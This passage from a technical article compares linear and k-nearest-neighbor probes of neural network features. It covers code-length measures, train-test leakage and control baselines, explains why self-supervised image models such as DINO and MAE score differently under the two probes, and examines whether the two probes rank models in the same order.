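Encoding the labels without any probe would take about 5,100 kbit. At the input layer, the probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the code for the random tags is 75% longer. Of ten probe designs tested at this layer, eight predicted the random tags more accurately, but none gave them a shorter code. Another way of calculating code length, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results.

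The same calculation works for a linear probe, using its softmax probabilities. Voita and Titov didn't apply it to kNN, but each label's share of the neighbors' votes can serve as its probability. A label with no votes would then have a probability of zero and take infinitely many bits to encode. Adding one extra vote, split evenly among all the labels, fixes this. With 45 tags and 20 neighbors, the correct label then takes 9.9 bits if it has no votes and 0.07 bits if it has all 20.

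A nearest-neighbor probe needs no retraining, because each new block is added to the bank. But k has to follow a rule chosen in advance, since a value that suits the full bank may be too large for the first 0.1% of it.

A kNN probe needs at least one training example of each word to learn random tags, because nothing about a new word predicts its tag. With real tags, a new word may land near others that have the same grammatical role. Accuracy should therefore be higher on real tags early in the learning curve, even if both curves end at the same accuracy. Linear and kNN probes learn at different rates anyway, so it is best to compare each probe's real-tag curve with its own random-tag curve.

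### When a probe recognizes the example

If a copy of a test image is in the bank, a kNN probe with k = 1 finds it at distance zero and returns its label. A larger k doesn't necessarily prevent this. In the usual weighted vote with τ = 0.07, a copy with similarity 1 counts about 300 times as much as a neighbor with similarity 0.6, so with k = 20 it outvotes 19 such neighbors combined.

Copies help linear probes too. Identical vectors get identical scores, so a probe with enough weights to fit every training label also classifies copies of the training vectors correctly. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a language-model control that should have been uninformative but gave an AUC close to 1.0, because duplicate activation vectors were in both the training and the test data. (AUC is the probability that a classifier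 ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Keeping all copies of a vector in the same fold removed this leak.

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found identical and near-identical images within and between common image collections. These copies mostly make up a small share of the images, but even a few can matter when two probes' scores differ by a fraction of a point.

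Test data can leak even when the training and test sets share no duplicates. If a patient's scans all carry one diagnosis and appear in both sets, a probe can predict the diagnosis by identifying the patient. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that two networks for tissue images gave slides from the same patient unusually similar vectors, with an excess cosine similarity of 0.27 for one network and 0.67 for the other. Paragraphs from one document or frames from one video can cause the same problem.

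Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, classified two-second segments of brain recordings from 63 people, 33 of them with major depression. The AUC was 0.9996 when segments from the same person could be in both the training and test data, but 0.939 when each person was in only one of the two. The inputs were the signal's power in different frequency bands, not hidden vectors, but overlap between training and test data can inflate a probe's score in the same way.

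Shuffling the diagnoses between people, while keeping the same label on all of a person's recordings, can reveal this kind of leak. This applies the idea of random tags to people instead of words. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* used this test on recordings of children's movements. When each child's recordings were in both the training and test sets, accuracy on the shuffled diagnoses was above 50%, and classifiers could identify every child perfectly. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* uses the same test on data from Parkinson's studies and notes that it only works directly when each person has a single label.

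Leakage can also change which classifier looks best. In *Refnd* (2026), a multilayer network beat a linear model on biological sequences by 0.065 in correlation when the split was random. When the split kept similar sequences together, the linear model scored slightly higher. *Refnd* didn't include kNN, but kNN relies directly on similar examples, so a random split could also favor it over a linear probe.

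### Controls for each probe

| Control | Linear probe | kNN probe |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled between examples | Refit for every shuffle | Shuffle the bank's labels and vote again |
| One random label per word, patient or other group | Compare with real accuracy | Same, but expect high control scores where groups form tight clusters |
| Untrained network | Same architecture and layer, several random starts | Same |
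| Raw inputs | Fit to pixels or word counts | Search among pixels or word counts |
| Grouped split | Keep each group in one fold | Same, or ignore neighbors from the query's own group |

Shuffling labels between examples mainly catches mistakes in the procedure and shows how much scores vary by chance. In simulations, Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, found that a test that kept the fitted probe fixed and only resampled the examples gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a test that refitted the probe after every shuffle. For kNN, the equivalent of refitting is to choose k again for each shuffle if the original k was tuned.

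For properties of words, a useful baseline alongside random tags is to give each word the same vector in every sentence. Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which works this way. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without any vector, 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. A probe could therefore score very well on BERT's vectors while using little information that depends on the sentence.

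Probing an untrained network indicates how much of a score comes from the architecture and the inputs. The result depends on which parts are untrained. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained input vectors and put an untrained network on top, and the linear probe still tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 97.2% for the trained first layer. When Li and colleagues randomized all of GPT-2, the logistic probe's accuracy fell by about 50 points. Code length can show differences more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov randomized ELMo's layers above the input, accuracy at the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code became 53% longer.

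These studies did not run kNN on the untrained networks, but the two probes would probably behave differently there. An untrained layer can make a property linearly decodable by accident. For example, if we pass the four clusters that no line could separate through a few dozen random ReLU units, their centers will almost certainly no longer lie in one plane, so a linear probe can separate them. A kNN probe gains less, because wide random layers tend to keep nearby points close together. Its score on an untrained network should therefore often be similar to its score on the raw inputs.

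Raw inputs can be informative on their own. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that uses only the frequencies of three- to five-character strings in the text. It also excludes whole types of scenario from training so that a probe can't succeed by recognizing a familiar setting.

Grouped splits are easier to run with kNN than with a linear probe, because kNN can ignore all stored examples from the query's own document or patient, while a linear probe must be refitted for each fold. Scoring the same examples with and without grouping then shows the effect of leakage. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) makes this comparison for image classifiers on 3,064 brain scans, using folds that keep each patient's scans together and folds of the same size that don't.

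If the label and the source of the data always coincide, no split into training and test sets can show which one the probe detects. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examines probes that seem to distinguish three kinds of reasoning, using questions from three datasets. If a second probe can identify the dataset equally well, the first may have learned only the format of the questions. Testing whether it detects reasoning or format then requires new data, with several kinds of reasoning in the same format.

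## Why do self-supervised image features score differently under the two probes?

On ImageNet, self-supervised networks nearly always score higher with a linear probe than with a kNN probe, but the gap ranges from less than two points to about 40. Its size depends on the network's training task, which of its vectors the probes read, and how researchers train the linear probe.

### The first paired scores

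In 2018 Wu and colleagues, who trained networks to tell every ImageNet photograph apart from every other, gave both scores for four architectures:

| Architecture | Linear probe | kNN probe |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 35.6% | 31.3% |
| VGG16 | 39.2% | 33.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 44.5% | 41.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.0% | 46.5% |

The probes in the two columns also used different features. The linear probe used the last group of convolutional layers, while kNN used the 128-number output that the network computes from them, so some of the gap may come from the compression to 128 numbers. On CIFAR-10, where both probes used the 128-number output, kNN scored 80.8% and the linear probe scored 75.4%.

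The split-brain autoencoder, an earlier method that learns by predicting some of an image's color channels from the others, had a much larger gap. On its third convolutional layer, a linear probe reached 35.4% and kNN only 8.9%. Compressing the vectors to 128 dimensions raised kNN to just 11.8%, so the number of dimensions explains little of the difference. Training never compares two images, so the loss doesn't directly control the distances between their vectors.

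### DINO's table from 2021

Caron and colleagues, who had turned to kNN because their linear scores shifted with the learning rate, published both scores for DINO and earlier methods. Their ImageNet table includes these results:

| Method | Architecture | Linear probe | kNN probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 69.1% | 60.7% | 8.4 |
| MoCo v2 | ResNet-50 | 71.1% | 61.9% | 9.2 |
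| Barlow Twins | ResNet-50 | 73.2% | 66.0% | 7.2 |
| OBoW | ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 61.9% | 11.9 |
| BYOL | ResNet-50 | 74.4% | 64.8% | 9.6 |
| SwAV | ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 65.7% | 9.6 |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 67.5% | 7.8 |
| DINO | ViT-S | 77.0% | 74.5% | 2.5 |

ViT-S is a small vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and computes a vector for each. It also computes a vector for a "class token", which collects information from the whole image.

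The linear and kNN probes rank OBoW and Barlow Twins in opposite orders. OBoW learns to predict which small visual patterns an image contains, while Barlow Twins learns features that stay similar across two altered versions of an image without duplicating one another. OBoW scores 0.6 points higher with a linear probe but 4.1 points lower with kNN. The linear gap amounts to 300 of the 50,000 validation images and could be due to differences in probe training, since those scores come from the original papers. The kNN gap is much harder to explain this way, so OBoW's neighbors are worse than its linear score would suggest.

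Part of the gap comes from how Caron and colleagues trained DINO's linear probes. For their main table, they trained the probes on randomly cropped and flipped images, while the kNN bank held one vector per image. In a separate test, both probes used the same vectors, without this cropping or flipping. For the ResNet-50, the linear score fell from 75.3% to 72.1%, which reduced its lead over kNN from 7.8 points to 4.6. For the ViT-S, it fell from 77.0% to 75.7%, which reduced the lead from 2.5 points to 1.2. The test also used a different solver, so removing the cropping and flipping may not account for the whole drop.

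Published kNN scores can also vary for what should be the same network. In *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective*, De Plaen, Jha and colleagues (2026) give BYOL's ResNet-50 a kNN score of 68.0%, while DINO's table gives it 64.8%. The linear scores differ by only 0.1 points. De Plaen and colleagues converted the weights from another software library, and the conversion, the image preprocessing or the choice of k could explain the kNN difference. A score of 68.0% would put BYOL ahead of DINO's ResNet-50.

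DINO's table also gives two networks trained with labels the same score under both probes (79.3% for ResNet-50 and 79.8% for ViT-S). The kNN entries probably don't come from a kNN probe. Caron and colleagues' text gives the same two numbers as the networks' ordinary supervised accuracy, and De Plaen and colleagues leave the kNN entry for the supervised ViT-S blank. The two probes can give very close scores on supervised features, but an exact match for both networks would be quite a coincidence.

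### Comparing images by similarity

A kNN probe should do well if the training loss compares images by similarity. Wu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with two versions of their loss. The first learned a separate weight vector for each training image, as an ordinary classifier does for each class. The second compared the images' representations directly instead. Switching from the first version to the second raised linear probe accuracy from 60.3% to 75.4% and kNN accuracy from 63.0% to 80.8%.

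They then approximated the second version by comparing each image with a random sample of others. Increasing the sample from 10 to 512 images raised linear accuracy by about 4 points, from 60.2% to 64.3%, but kNN accuracy by 15 points, from 63.4% to 78.4%.

Training with a cosine-similarity loss does not by itself close the gap between the two probes' scores. SimCLR and MoCo v2 both use such a loss, and their ResNet-50 gaps are 8.4 and 9.2 points. DINO has a smaller gap, although its loss compares two probability distributions computed from different crops of the same image.

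The form of the loss matters in DINO. When Caron and colleagues replaced its cross-entropy loss with squared error in a ViT-S trained for 300 epochs, the linear score fell from 76.1% to 62.4% and the kNN score from 72.8% to 52.6%, widening the gap from 3.3 to 9.8 points. The cross-entropy version sharpens its targets, which concentrates each image's probability on a few of 65,536 outputs. This may gather similar images into tight groups, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

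### The discarded projection head

One reason a similarity loss may not produce good neighbors is that most of these methods apply it to a different vector from the one the probes read. They add a small network (the projection head) on top of the main network (the backbone) and compute the loss from the head's output. After training, researchers discard the head and probe the backbone's output.

If the backbone's vectors vary a lot with crop position, two crops of one photograph are far apart in the backbone. The head can give that variation a weight near zero, which keeps the loss low. A low loss therefore guarantees that matching views are close after the head but not before it. A linear probe on the backbone can ignore the variation in the same way, but a kNN probe can't, so crop position influences which neighbors it finds. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Wu and colleagues, kNN used the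 vectors that the loss had compared, which may be why it did so well.

A deeper projection head can improve kNN accuracy in the layer before it. Caron and colleagues trained DINO's ViT-S for 100 epochs with heads of different depths and ran kNN on the backbone. Accuracy was 62.2% with two linear layers in the head, 68.0% with three and 69.3% with four. They measured only kNN in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the gap between kNN and linear-probe accuracy also narrowed. Running both probes before and after the head of the same network would separate the head's effect from that of the loss.

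### Small crops

Many methods train on two large crops of each image. DINO and SwAV add several small crops and train the network to match its output for each small crop to its output for a large one. This technique, called multi-crop, tends to raise kNN scores more than linear-probe scores.

Multi-crop used to make BYOL and similar methods unstable. These methods use an extra network, the predictor, to predict one crop's vector from another's. De Plaen and colleagues traced the problem to using one predictor for both large and small crops, and gave each type of crop its own. They then compared ResNet-50 networks trained for 200 passes with and without small crops:

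| Method | Linear, without | Linear, with | kNN, without | kNN, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 70.7% | 74.7% | 63.1% | 69.5% |
| SimSiam | 69.9% | 73.9% | 60.2% | 65.3% |
| MoCo v3 | 71.4% | 75.2% | 64.5% | 68.7% |

All three kNN gains are larger than the corresponding linear gains, though for MoCo v3 the difference is only 0.4 points. The linear probes use the backbone's features, but the paper describes kNN as running "on the embedding space", so kNN may have used different vectors.

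The benefit does not depend on the crops being small. With BYOL, hiding a random region of one view instead of using small crops raised the linear score by 3.0 points and the kNN score by 5.5. Adding two more large crops raised them by only 1.0 and 1.2. The DINO experiments show a similar pattern. Training a ViT-S without the small crops lowered the linear score by 3.6 points and the kNN score by 4.9.

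A likely explanation is that matching part of a scene to the whole reduces the variation that comes from which part is visible. kNN gains more from this reduction because a linear probe could already give such variation little weight.

### Architecture

DINO's gap is much smaller on a vision transformer than on a ResNet-50, but the architecture doesn't have this effect with every method. Caron and colleagues trained four methods on both architectures for 300 passes:

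| Method | Linear, ResNet-50 | Linear, ViT-S | kNN, ResNet-50 | kNN, ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 71.1% | 71.6% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| BYOL | 72.7% | 71.4% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| SwAV | 74.1% | 71.8% | 65.4% | 64.7% |
| DINO | 74.5% | 76.1% | 65.6% | 72.8% |

Switching to the ViT-S narrows the gap between DINO's linear and kNN scores from 8.9 points to 3.3, and BYOL's from 7.3 to 4.8. SwAV's gap narrows only slightly, and MoCo v2's widens from 8.2 to 9.6. On the ViT-S, the linear scores of MoCo v2, BYOL and SwAV are within half a point of each other, but their kNN scores differ by up to almost five points.

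Caron and colleagues conclude that kNN comes close to the linear probe only when DINO is combined with a vision transformer. They also mention CsMI, a method from the same period that reached strong kNN scores with convolutional networks. Like DINO, CsMI uses small crops and a second network whose weights are a running average of the first network's.

The architectures also differ in ways that could directly affect which images are nearest neighbors. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers per image and a ViT-S produces 384, so the ResNet has more room for irrelevant variation. The ResNet's numbers are never negative, so all its vectors point in broadly similar directions, which can distort cosine similarity unless the researcher subtracts the mean first. Neither explanation accounts for MoCo v2, whose gap is larger on the ViT-S.

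The gap on the ViT-S isn't small on every task either. On Oxford-102, a collection of flower photographs, a logistic probe on DINO's ViT-S reached 96.4% and kNN reached 89.1%. That 7.3-point gap is close to the ResNet-50's 7.7.

### Masked autoencoders

The two probes' scores differ most for networks that learn by filling in missing pixels. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides about 75% of an image's patches. Its encoder, a vision transformer, processes the visible patches, and a decoder uses the encoder's output to predict the hidden pixels. After training, researchers discard the decoder and probe the encoder on whole images.

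This loss does not train the model to summarize the image in a single vector. Information about an object can stay in the vectors of the patches that show it, mixed with details of color and texture that help to predict pixels. A linear probe usually takes as input either the average patch vector or the class token to represent the whole image.

Averaging the patch vectors can dilute information about an object that covers only part of the image. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Suppose a bird covers 49 of them and shifts each of those vectors by δ in some direction. The average vector then shifts by δ/4, and the bird's contribution to a squared distance falls from δ² to δ²/16. The average also includes whatever the other 147 patches encode about the background.

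An attentive probe learns which patches to use. In its simplest form, it has a learned query vector q and two learned matrices, K and V, and combines the patch vectors z_i as follows:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot K z_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot K z_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad u = \sum_i a_i V z_i$$

The weights a_i add up to one. If the bird's patches match the query well, they get most of the weight. A linear classifier then takes u as its input. In *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026) used a stronger version with a small nonlinear network between the attention step and the classifier. They trained linear and attentive probes on many frozen networks under the same protocol.

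The next table lists their results beside the scores De Plaen and colleagues collected. All are ImageNet accuracies for ViT-B, a larger vision transformer with vectors of 768 numbers.

| Method | kNN, De Plaen and colleagues | Linear, De Plaen and colleagues | Linear, Lowe and colleagues | Attentive, Lowe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 27.1% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 76.0% |
| MoCo v3 | 71.4% | 76.7% | 76.2% | 77.3% |
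| DINO | 76.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| iBOT | 77.1% | 79.5% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

The two sets of linear scores differ by less than a point, so comparing across the table is reasonable. MAE scores 49 points below DINO with kNN, about 10 below with a linear probe, and less than 2 below with an attentive probe.

MAE gains 9 points from an attentive probe, possibly because its content is spread over patches. The attentive probe is also nonlinear, so some of the gain could come from its extra capacity. But it adds only 0.2 points for DINO, 0.4 for iBOT and 1.1 for MoCo v3, so capacity alone doesn't produce a large gain on every network.

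The geometry of MAE's vectors is a more likely cause of the 41-point gap between kNN and the linear probe than the spread of class information over patches. Details that help to predict pixels probably account for most of the variance in these vectors, so images with similar colors and layouts become neighbors even when they show different things. A linear probe can give little weight to the directions that encode those details. Running kNN again after whitening the vectors would be a useful check. The spread over patches is a poorer explanation because both probes normally use one vector per image. If they used the same vector here, enough class information survived the averaging for a linear probe to reach 68%.

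Masking alone does not explain a low kNN score, since iBOT also predicts hidden patches and has the highest kNN score in the table. iBOT predicts a teacher network's outputs for those patches instead of their pixels, and it trains the class token to match across views, as DINO does.

Lowe and colleagues tested the effect of the prediction target more directly by training a ViT-S with their own method, Bootleg, for 300 passes and changing only what the network had to predict. With pixels as the target, a linear probe on the average patch vector scored 52.9% and the attentive probe 66.7%. With the activations of four layers of a teacher network as the target, the scores were 67.8% and 74.4%, so the gap between the probes roughly halved. In a longer run, kNN accuracy rose quickly during training when the targets were activations but not when they were pixels.

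### When each class shrinks to a point

Training with labels can make the two probes agree. In neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020, long supervised training draws the last-layer vectors of each class toward the class mean.

Suppose every vector lies within a distance r of its class mean, and the means are at least D apart. Two vectors of the same class are then at most 2r apart, and two vectors of different classes are at least D − 2r apart. If r is less than D/4, every vector is closer to all members of its own class than to any vector from another class, so a Euclidean kNN probe is always right as long as the bank has at least k examples of each class.

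A linear probe is always right too. Give each class c its mean μ_c as the weight vector and −‖μ_c‖²/2 as the constant. The difference between the scores of classes c and j is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert h-\mu_j\rVert^2 - \lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2\right)$$

which is positive whenever h is closer to μ_c than to μ_j. This probe always picks the class with the nearest mean.

If a new image of a cat lands close to the mean for dogs, both probes make the same mistake and call it a dog. Their scores can therefore be almost equal even when accuracy is well below 100%, as long as new images land close to one of the class means. It also matters that the probes test the same classes the network learned, because if the features of all dog images shrink to one point, neither probe can tell the breeds apart.

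Feeney and Hughes (2023), in *SINCERE*, compared the probes on networks trained with two supervised contrastive losses, which use labels to pull images of the same class together and push other images away. SupCon is the older loss. It can also push images of the same class apart, which SINCERE is designed to prevent. These are their test accuracies for ResNet-50 networks on images of 32 × 32 pixels:

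| Dataset | Loss | Linear probe | kNN, k = 1 | kNN, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SupCon | 95.78% | 95.53% | 95.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | SINCERE | 95.93% | 95.88% | 95.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | SupCon | 75.96% | 76.54% | 76.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | SINCERE | 75.86% | 76.23% | 76.13% |

The two probes' scores always differ by less than 0.6 points, and kNN is slightly ahead on CIFAR-100. Even on that dataset, where the probes get about a quarter of the answers wrong, the scores stay close, as they would if the classes had largely collapsed. However, similar accuracy doesn't show that the probes make the same mistakes.

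This agreement does not require complete collapse. For each CIFAR-10 test image, Feeney and Hughes measured the cosine similarity to the nearest training image of the same class and to the nearest one of another class. The medians were 0.85 apart with SINCERE and 0.27 apart with SupCon, but kNN accuracy was almost the same. A small margin is enough for a kNN probe because it only needs the right neighbors to rank first.

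Self-supervised training doesn't use labels, so it doesn't directly pull images of the same class together. The methods above match views of one image, and some also push different images apart, even two images of the same dog breed. Images within a class therefore still vary a lot in their features, and how much this affects an image's nearest neighbors depends on the method.

### Newer networks

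The gap persists in newer networks. De Plaen and colleagues' method, MULAN, combines small crops with partly hidden views. Trained on ImageNet, its ResNet-50 scores 76.7% with a linear probe and 70.9% with kNN, and its ViT-B scores 78.3% and 74.2%. DINO's ViT-B has nearly the same linear score, 78.2%, but its kNN score is 1.9 points higher than that of MULAN's ViT-B.

Lowe and colleagues more recently compared linear and attentive probes. They used images of 224 × 224 pixels, trained each probe for 20 passes with 25 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty, and reported the combination with the best validation accuracy, which slightly favors every network. The linear score is the higher of the scores from the average patch vector and the class token. The table shows their results for ViT-L, a larger transformer, on ImageNet and on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of plants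 and animals with many similar species.

| Method | ImageNet, linear | ImageNet, attentive | iNaturalist, linear | iNaturalist, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 75.5% | 79.5% | 51.8% | 76.3% |
| iBOT | 80.3% | 79.2% | 66.5% | 74.3% |
| Bootleg | 79.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% | 77.1% |
| CAPI | 77.6% | 83.2% | 47.6% | 80.7% |
| DINOv2 | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.2% | 87.3% |

CAPI and DINOv2 use patches of 14 × 14 pixels instead of 16 × 16, which gives them about 30% more patch vectors per image. DINOv2 also learned from a larger network, trained on a different image collection, so its lead is not due only to its method.

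CAPI, which predicts representations of hidden patches, scores 33 points higher on iNaturalist with an attentive probe than with a linear probe. This moves it from 19 points behind iBOT to 6 points ahead. DINOv2 gains only 0.5 points on ImageNet and 4.1 on iNaturalist from the same change, so a linear probe can already read most of the class information from its pooled vectors.

LeJEPA aims for features with equal variance in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun report that a linear probe on a frozen ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer trained with this method, scores 79% on ImageNet. Their theorems cover both linear and kNN probes, so a kNN score for the same network would be a useful test of them.

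Small LeJEPA networks trained on Galaxy10, a collection of galaxy images, did better on that dataset than DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which were trained on natural images, in tests with linear probes and fine-tuning. A strong ImageNet score under either probe is therefore weak evidence of how well a network's features will work on very different images.

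## Do the two probes rank models in the same order?

Linear and kNN probes rank image models in almost the same order when the models range from very weak to very strong. When the models are close in quality, the order often depends on the probe. In the DINO paper's table, for example, OBoW scores higher than Barlow Twins with a linear probe but lower with kNN.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. If d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks, and there are n models and no ties, it equals

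$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation is 1 if the two probes rank the models in the same order, −1 if one order reverses the other, and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. It uses only the ranks, so a lead of 0.1 points has the same effect as a lead of 10.

### Twenty-six models on ImageNet

Marks, Knott and colleagues ran the largest direct test in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024; journal version in the *International Journal of Computer Vision*, 2025). They scored 26 ImageNet-pretrained models (17 ResNet-50s and nine ViT-Bs) on ImageNet in five ways: with kNN, with a linear probe, and by fine-tuning the whole network on 100%, 10% or 1% of the labels.

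The two probes ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99, when every model got the same probe settings. The kNN probe used standardized coordinates, Euclidean distance and k = 20. The linear probe trained for 100 passes, with the same base learning rate for every model. It followed a batch normalization layer that standardized each coordinate during training.

The two probes' scores differ much more than their rankings do. In the accuracies that Marks and colleagues published, the linear probe scores higher for all 26 models, by 2.7 points (DINO's ViT-B) to 22.9 points (RotNet, an early method that learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated). The rankings stay similar because the models' kNN scores are spread widely, from 12% to 76%. Weaker models tend to have larger gaps between the two probes.

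Of the 325 possible pairs of models, 13 change places between the two probes. Three of those pairs are among the top five models:

| ViT-B model | kNN probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| iBOT | 76.0% (1st) | 78.9% (1st) |
| DINO | 74.9% (2nd) | 77.6% (4th) |
| MILAN | 73.2% (3rd) | 78.8% (2nd) |
| MoCo v3 | 70.9% (4th) | 76.3% (5th) |
| BEiT v2 | 70.0% (5th) | 78.2% (3rd) |

Within these five, the rank correlation is only 0.5. DINO leads BEiT v2, which learns by predicting hidden patches, by 4.9 points with kNN but trails it by 0.6 with a linear probe. Further down, MAE trails PIRL, an older method that matches altered views of an image, by 1.8 points with kNN but leads it by 8.0 with a linear probe. A correlation of 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that the probes will agree on the best of several strong models.

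Random variation in probe training is unlikely to explain the larger swaps in rank, since three runs of the linear probe on SimCLR's features differed by at most 0.05 points. But those runs all used the same frozen network, and pretraining it again could shift its score by more. A gap as small as the 0.1 points between DINO's and MoCo v3's ResNet-50s under the linear probe therefore doesn't establish which model ranks higher.

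Fine-tuning ranks the models in a noticeably different order from either probe. EVA, another method that predicts hidden patches, comes fourth after fine-tuning on all the labels but 15th with the linear probe and 16th with kNN. All nine ViT-Bs have the same architecture, yet fine-tuning beats the linear probe by 3.6 points for iBOT and by 24.7 for MaskFeat, which predicts the edge patterns of hidden patches. These numbers come from Marks and colleagues, but they fit poorly with their view that most of the difference between linear probing and fine-tuning is due to the architecture rather than the training method.

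### What normalization changes

Marks and colleagues also ran both probes on the raw features. Some models gained enormously from normalization, while others hardly changed:

| Model | kNN, raw | kNN, normalized | Linear, raw | Linear, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT-B | 74.7% | 74.9% | 76.7% | 77.6% |
| MoCo v2, ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 58.7% | 60.0% | 70.4% |
| SimSiam, ResNet-50 | 57.5% | 57.9% | 38.1% | 69.2% |
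| MAE, ViT-B | 26.6% | 47.7% | 58.7% | 66.7% |
| MaskFeat, ViT-B | 13.7% | 30.0% | 3.7% | 51.7% |

SimSiam's linear score rises by 31 points and its kNN score by less than one, so unequal scales across its coordinates can't be the main problem. The cause is more likely the overall size of the vectors, or a large mean that they all share. Both affect how fast a linear probe learns without changing which vectors are Euclidean neighbors. If all vectors are ten times smaller, a training step at the same learning rate changes the probe's scores by only a hundredth as much, and 100 training passes may not make up for this.

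For MAE and MaskFeat, kNN improves a lot too, so the relative scales of their coordinates were also a problem. Standardization cuts the gap between MAE's kNN score and its normalized linear score from 40 points to 19, so scale explains about half of this unusually large gap. Whitening might close more of it, but Marks and colleagues didn't try that.

The published accuracies give a rank correlation between the two probes of 0.99 with normalization and 0.93 without it. Normalizing only the linear probe's features gives 0.96. Normalization has a modest effect on the overall correlation but can greatly change an individual model's rank. On a set of clip-art images, SimSiam ranks last of the 26 models with a linear probe on unnormalized features, at 1.0%, and seventh with normalized features, at 63.9%. Its kNN score changes only from 39.2% to 41.3%.

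Standardizing features sometimes lowered kNN accuracy on datasets other than ImageNet. SimCLR's kNN accuracy fell from 73.1% to 64.2% on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and from 27.6% to 18.0% on Quickdraw, a set of simple line drawings. One possible reason is that standardization, like whitening, can amplify noise. Marks and colleagues describe the effect of normalization as either strongly positive or insignificant, which holds fairly well on ImageNet but not in these cases. Reporting kNN scores for both raw and standardized features is safer than assuming that standardizing helps.

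### Does the order carry over to other data?

A ranking on ImageNet is mainly useful if it holds on other datasets. Marks and colleagues therefore used kNN, a linear probe and full fine-tuning to score all the models on each of eleven others: Pascal VOC, Caltech-256, CIFAR-100, a collection of bird photographs, a smaller version of iNaturalist, and six collections that show ImageNet's classes in different styles.

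The ranking of models by linear probe on ImageNet had an average correlation of 0.85 with the rankings on the other datasets, compared with 0.84 for the ranking by kNN probe. This difference is too small to justify preferring either probe.

The type of dataset mattered more. When the new data had mostly different classes, the order of models' kNN scores on it had a correlation of 0.96 with their ImageNet kNN scores, 0.95 with their ImageNet linear scores, and only 0.62 with their scores from full fine-tuning on ImageNet. ImageNet scores predicted the order less reliably when the style changed, such as from photographs to paintings or sketches. Whether the new classes were broad or fine-grained made no notable difference.

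The two probes also agree less on some of these datasets. On Quickdraw, a dataset of line drawings, the correlation between normalized kNN and linear scores is 0.82, based on the published accuracies. EVA ranks first with kNN but fifth with a linear probe, while iBOT ranks seventh with kNN but first with a linear probe.

Fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet's labels was the best predictor of how models rank after fine-tuning on new datasets, ahead of both probes. Marks and colleagues suggest two reasons. Most of the new datasets are smaller than ImageNet, so fine-tuning on them takes about as many training steps as fine-tuning on a fraction of ImageNet. The probes also used batch normalization or standardized features, while ordinary fine-tuning did not.

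All of these tests involve classifying whole images. *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2021) tested 13 self-supervised ResNet-50s on a wider range of 40 tasks. It compared ImageNet accuracy with performance on other tasks using Pearson's correlation, which measures how close a relation is to a straight line. The correlation was 0.93 for linear probes on other image collections with plenty of labels. For finding objects in images, it was 0.79 with a frozen network and 0.33 with fine-tuning, and for labelling every pixel it was 0.19. Even perfect agreement between kNN and linear probes on ImageNet would therefore be weak evidence about tasks that depend on where things are in an image.

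### Models that differ only in their training images

Marks and colleagues compared very different methods. *Less Is More* is a harder test because its networks differ only in the images they learned from. It trains the same type of ViT-B from scratch on either a full archive of satellite images or selected parts of it, then scores the frozen networks on five classification tasks with both probes.

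With DINOv2 as the training method, both probes rank the four training sets in the same order. With LeJEPA, they agree on the best and the worst but swap the two in between. A subset of the most built-up places beats one chosen by SemDeDup, a method that removes near-duplicates, by 1.2 points with a linear probe but trails it by 0.2 with kNN. The main result, that every selected subset beats the full archive, holds for both probes and both training methods.

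They agree much less on a second archive, which contains 302 million small images of the United States. The networks learned from it by predicting hidden patches, as MAE does. These are their average scores on the five tasks:

| Training images | kNN probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Full archive | 61.9 | 69.0 |
| Random 1% | 62.1 | 68.8 |
| Most built-up 1% | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| SemDeDup, 1% | 62.5 | 69.4 |
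| GeoSelect, 1% | 63.3 | 68.9 |

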